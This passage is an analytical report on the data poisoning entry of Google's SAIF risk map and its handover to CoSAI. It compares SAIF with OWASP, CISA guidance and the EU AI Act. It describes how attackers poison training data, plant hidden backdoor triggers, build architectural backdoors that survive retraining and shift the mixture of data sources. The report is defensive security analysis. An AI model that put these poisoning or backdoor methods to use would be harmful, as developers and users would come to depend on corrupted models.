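- **Data:** the original sources, the filtering and processing steps, and the finished training set.
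- **Infrastructure:** the model's code, the training, tuning and evaluation process, storage, and the systems that run the model for users.
- **Model:** the model itself and the filters on its inputs and outputs.
- **Application:** the product built on the model and any agents it calls.

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* marks where each risk is "introduced", "exposed" and "mitigated". A risk is introduced where a person or process can let it in, exposed where someone can notice or encounter it, and mitigated where an organisation can act against it.

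### The entry on data poisoning

Google's *Risks* defines data poisoning as altering the data sources used in training or retraining to "degrade model performance, skew results towards a specific outcome, or create hidden backdoors". The attacker may delete data, modify it or inject new examples. The NIST definitions do not explicitly include deletion.

Google describes three routes:

- **Before ingestion.** Someone pollutes a public source, such as a website, and the organisation later collects it.
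- **In storage.** A malicious insider, or someone using an insider's account, alters a dataset the organisation already holds.
- **In training or tuning.** The same kind of attacker submits poisoned prompts and responses for the tuning data.

The map's three locations for data poisoning are as follows.

| Location | What Google lists |
|---|---|
| Introduced | Throughout the data lifecycle: before ingestion, during processing or training, and in storage |
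| Exposed | In filtering and processing, in training, tuning and evaluation, and in the model's inaccurate, malicious or unexpected outputs |
| Mitigated | Early in development, through data sanitization, secure systems, access controls and integrity checks |

A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, so checking the model's outputs is an unreliable way to find one. SAIF's map also offers little help to a developer who finds the poison late, because none of the controls it lists for data poisoning repairs a model that has already learned from the poisoned data.

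Google's "real example" of data poisoning is a demonstration by researchers that web-scale datasets can be polluted cheaply. For tampering with a model's source, Google cites an actual attack on the software library PyTorch.

Google names only "Model Creators" as able to mitigate data poisoning. The other role in SAIF is the "Model Consumer", who uses models to build products.

### The five controls

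Google lists five controls for data poisoning. The table combines that list with the definitions in Google's *Controls*.

| Control | What it requires | How it helps against poisoning | Who can implement it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data sanitization | Finding poisoned or sensitive data in training and evaluation sets, then removing or fixing it | Keeps out poison that the developer can recognise | Creators |
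| Model and data access control | Giving as few people as possible inside the organisation access to data and models | Leaves fewer insiders and accounts that could alter the data | Creators, and consumers that store models |
| Model and data integrity management | Protecting data, models and code in a way that can be verified | Reveals changes made after the organisation recorded a trusted version | Creators, and consumers that store models |
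| Model and data inventory management | Tracking all data, code, models and tools that transform data | Shows which models may have used a bad dataset | Creators, and consumers that store models |
| Secure-by-default ML tooling | Using software and hardware that are secure without special configuration | Gives intruders fewer ways into the training system | Creators, and consumers that store models |

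For sanitization, Curry and Beanish suggest automatic checks that raise an alert when the distribution of values in a dataset shifts or the number of empty values jumps. Such checks are better at catching bulk tampering than a small number of planted documents. For integrity, they suggest comparing hashes when files are uploaded and keeping old versions of each file, so that an administrator can restore one known to be good.

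Sanitization is the only one of the five controls that examines what the data contains. Someone could plant a false claim on a web page that a developer's crawler later collects. Even if only authorised staff can open the stored copy, its hash matches, the inventory lists it and the software is secure, the false claim still goes into training unless sanitization catches it. Preventing poisoning that occurs before ingestion therefore depends almost entirely on sanitization, although the inventory can help the developer trace the damage afterwards.

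Google's *Risk Self Assessment* is a questionnaire that produces a report on an organisation's risks and suggests mitigations, according to Google's *SAIF Risk Assessment*. The questionnaire lists only four controls for data poisoning and omits inventory management. This looks like an oversight, because its data poisoning section includes a question about whether the organisation has a complete inventory of its models and datasets, and Google's page on controls maps inventory management to data poisoning.

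A more important flaw is that the question about access controls covers unauthorised "reading or copying" of data but not writing to it, which a poisoner needs to do. An organisation could truthfully answer yes even if every employee could edit the training set. A separate question, about whether anyone could tamper with the data undetected, partly makes up for this.

### Is poisoning like changing a program's logic?

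Google compares data poisoning to maliciously modifying an application's logic. The questionnaire compares only the impact of the two attacks, which is a more defensible claim.

The comparison holds because training data determines much of a model's behaviour, as code does in ordinary software. Someone with access to a traditional spam filter could add a rule that delivers any message containing "blue heron". Someone attacking a filter that learns could produce the same result for users by adding mislabelled messages to its training data. Google makes this point in its description of the map's components, saying that data takes over aspects of the role that code used to play.

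The comparison between poisoning a model and changing a program's code fails when someone tries to find the change and undo it. A poisoned model's weights contain no added line to delete, whereas a programmer can compare two versions of a traditional filter, find the added rule and remove it without changing anything else.

The dataset is easier to inspect than the weights. If the developer kept an earlier version, comparing the two will show which records someone added or changed. Curry and Beanish's advice to keep old versions therefore helps, but the developer still has to retrain or repair the model. If the web page was already poisoned when the crawler copied it, there may be no clean version to restore.

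The two attacks also differ in the access they need. An attacker usually has to get into a company's code, or code it depends on, to change its application, but may be able to poison a model with only a comment on a public web page. The result of poisoning is less certain, though, while a rule added to the application's code takes effect as soon as the program runs.

### Three related risks

Three other SAIF entries also concern what a model learns or what it becomes.

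**Unauthorized Training Data** means training a model on data the developer isn't allowed to use for that purpose. Google's examples are user data without proper consent, unlicensed copyrighted work and legally restricted data. The harm Google describes is legal or ethical, and it can occur even if nobody altered the data and the model works well.

**Model Source Tampering** means interfering with a model's code, weights or the software it depends on. In the PyTorch attack, someone got a malicious package installed in place of a genuine one used by a test version of the library. This entry covers most of what Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning.

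SAIF also covers backdoors in a model's architecture, which Google says can survive full retraining. The model's code defines its layers and how they connect, so an attacker could change the code to add a connection that detects a trigger and passes a signal straight to the output. Retraining replaces the weights, but the code still builds the same connection.

**Model Deployment Tampering** means interfering with the systems that release or run a model. Google gives the example of security flaws in TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models, that could have let attackers execute their own code.

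The entries differ in what retraining from scratch would change. The third column below assumes that the developer retrains on only clean, authorised data but keeps the same code and deployment systems.

| SAIF entry | What is wrong | Would retraining fix it? | Who can mitigate it, according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Poisoning | The data, because someone altered it | Yes | Creators |
| Unauthorized Training Data | The right to use the data | Yes for the new model, though past use may still be unlawful | Creators |
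| Model Source Tampering | The code, dependencies or weights | Yes for altered weights, no for altered code | Creators |
| Model Deployment Tampering | The systems that release or run the model | No | Creators and consumers |

The questionnaire blurs the distinction between the first and third entries by describing Model Source Tampering as tampering with the model's "code or data". Taken literally, that description would include all data poisoning. The full entry is a better guide because it refers to code, dependencies and weights.

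Some people call poisoning and tampering "integrity" risks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes data poisoning as an integrity attack in its 2025 list of risks for language model applications. SAIF has no integrity category of risk, but it has an integrity control, which Google's controls page links to only two risks, Data Poisoning and Model Source Tampering.

Four invented cases show how to apply the entries:

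- A shop trains a chatbot on customers' private messages without their consent. This is Unauthorized Training Data, even if every message is genuine.
- A bank employee relabels 200 fraudulent payments as legitimate so that the next fraud detector will miss similar ones. This is Data Poisoning.
- An intruder makes a company's release system load a different model from the one its testers approved. This is Model Deployment Tampering, because the approved model is unchanged.
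- An attacker compromises a software package that cleans training data, and the package silently changes some of the records. This fits both Model Source Tampering and Data Poisoning.

In the last case the developer has to act on both entries. If they restore the dataset but keep the package, the package will poison the data again on the next run. Replacing the package doesn't fix a model already trained on the altered records.

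The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) points out that developers often set how much training text comes from each kind of source, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An attacker who raised the forums' share to 50% would train the model on ten times as much forum text without changing any documents.

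CoSAI discusses this example under data poisoning. It fits SAIF's wording less well, because the sources stay the same and the attacker has arguably tampered with the training code. Data poisoning still seems the better label, since the attacker has changed the mixture of examples that the model learns from. The example also shows why integrity checks should cover the training settings as well as the files.

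### Are model creators the only ones who can act?

Naming only creators seems to overlook customers who tune models. For example, an insurer might buy access to a language model and tune it on its own claims records. A dishonest employee could poison those records, and the company that built the original model might never see them. If the insurer thinks of itself as a customer, it may read "Model Creators" and conclude that it doesn't need to address data poisoning.

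Google's definition of a Model Creator resolves this objection because it covers anyone who trains or develops a model for their own use or for others. Google adds that many creators start from an existing model and tune it, and Curry and Beanish refer to cloud customers who "create" models by fine-tuning. The insurer is therefore a consumer of the original model and the creator of the tuned one.

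This settles who is responsible for the insurer's own data, but there are two creators and no rule for dividing the work between them. The insurer can't sanitize the original pretraining data, which it has probably never seen, and the original developer doesn't hold the claims records. The entry would be clearer if it made each creator responsible for the data it adds and recommended that the first creator tell the second how it checked the original data.

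A company that doesn't train models can also do more about data poisoning than the entry suggests. According to Google's page on controls, consumers that store models can implement four of the five controls for this risk. They can't stop poison from entering someone else's training data, but they can record which model they use and check that nobody has changed their copy. Google also applies its assurance controls, such as adversarial testing and incident response, to every risk and to both roles.

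Google doesn't apply its "who can mitigate" label consistently. For Model Exfiltration, the theft of a model, it lists three of the controls it lists for data poisoning, but it names both creators and consumers instead of only creators. The reason may be that a consumer can prevent the theft of its own copy, whereas only a creator can prevent poisoning. If so, the poisoning label correctly identifies who can prevent the attack but leaves out others who can reduce the harm.

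### The Coalition for Secure AI's version

On 16 September 2025, OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced that Google had given SAIF data, including the risk map, to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). The standards body OASIS Open hosts CoSAI, which then had more than 40 industry partners. The map became the CoSAI Risk Map, and the coalition promised to keep updating it. CoSAI says it now keeps the map in a public code repository, where outsiders can see and propose changes.

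The most important change for data poisoning is in the roles, which grew from two on SAIF's pages to eight in the CoSAI Risk Map. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) lists the eight as data providers, model providers, organisations that run models, platform providers, providers of agent software, application developers, governance staff and users.

Data providers, such as data marketplaces and companies that license datasets, had no role of their own in SAIF. CoSAI makes them responsible for checking the quality of their data and tracking its provenance. Model providers are responsible for secure training and for documenting where a model came from. The framework's main principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party.

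For instance, if the insurer buys extra claims records from a data broker, the broker is accountable for the records it sells, the original developer for the base model, and the insurer for the tuned model. SAIF's two roles would not cover the broker.

The new roles don't cover every source of data. Someone who runs a forum hasn't agreed to supply training data just because a crawler copies its pages, so it would make little sense to hold that person accountable for a stranger's poisoned comment. Whoever compiles a dataset from the open web, or trains on it, is responsible for checking the text.

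The new wording is also less clear than Google's about who counts as a model provider. CoSAI says that model providers "tune" models, but then refers to people who significantly modify models "for distribution". An insurer that tunes a model only for its own staff might be unsure whether this covers it, whereas SAIF's definition plainly does.

Google was a founding sponsor of CoSAI, but three months before the donation CoSAI had criticised SAIF and other frameworks for focusing on deployed models and paying too little attention to how models are built. It said they neglected provenance, cryptographic integrity checks and pretrained models from untrusted sources. For data poisoning, the first part of this criticism is too harsh, since SAIF covers the risk from data collection to training and includes a control for integrity. The point about untrusted pretrained models is stronger, because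 the entry lists no role for someone who only downloads a model.

### Other frameworks and the law

OWASP's list of risks for language model applications puts data poisoning and model tampering, which SAIF separates, under one entry, LLM04:2025, "Data and Model Poisoning". The entry covers pretraining and tuning data, as well as the data used for embeddings, the numerical representations that many systems use to retrieve documents. Poisoning a document store can therefore fall under OWASP's entry even if no model trains on the documents, which makes the entry broader than SAIF's definition of data poisoning.

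OWASP's separate AI security guide also covers models that several organisations build together. *Development-time threats* notes that spreading training data among the partners can reduce some risks, but collaboration also gives attackers more places to insert poisoned data.

MITRE ATLAS is organised around the techniques attackers use and includes case studies, such as the VirusTotal submissions and Tay. A security team could use ATLAS to work out how someone might attack its data, then use SAIF to choose controls and decide who should implement them.

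In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers three data risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling its training data. It recommends measures such as provenance records, digital signatures and hashes. This guidance is more specific than SAIF's short descriptions of its controls, though both are only advisory.

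Article 15 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, sets legal requirements for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article lists "model poisoning" (attacks on pretrained components used in training) as a separate threat. The main duty falls on the system's provider. As in SAIF, a company can take on new responsibilities by changing what it bought, because someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider.

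The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law delayed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.
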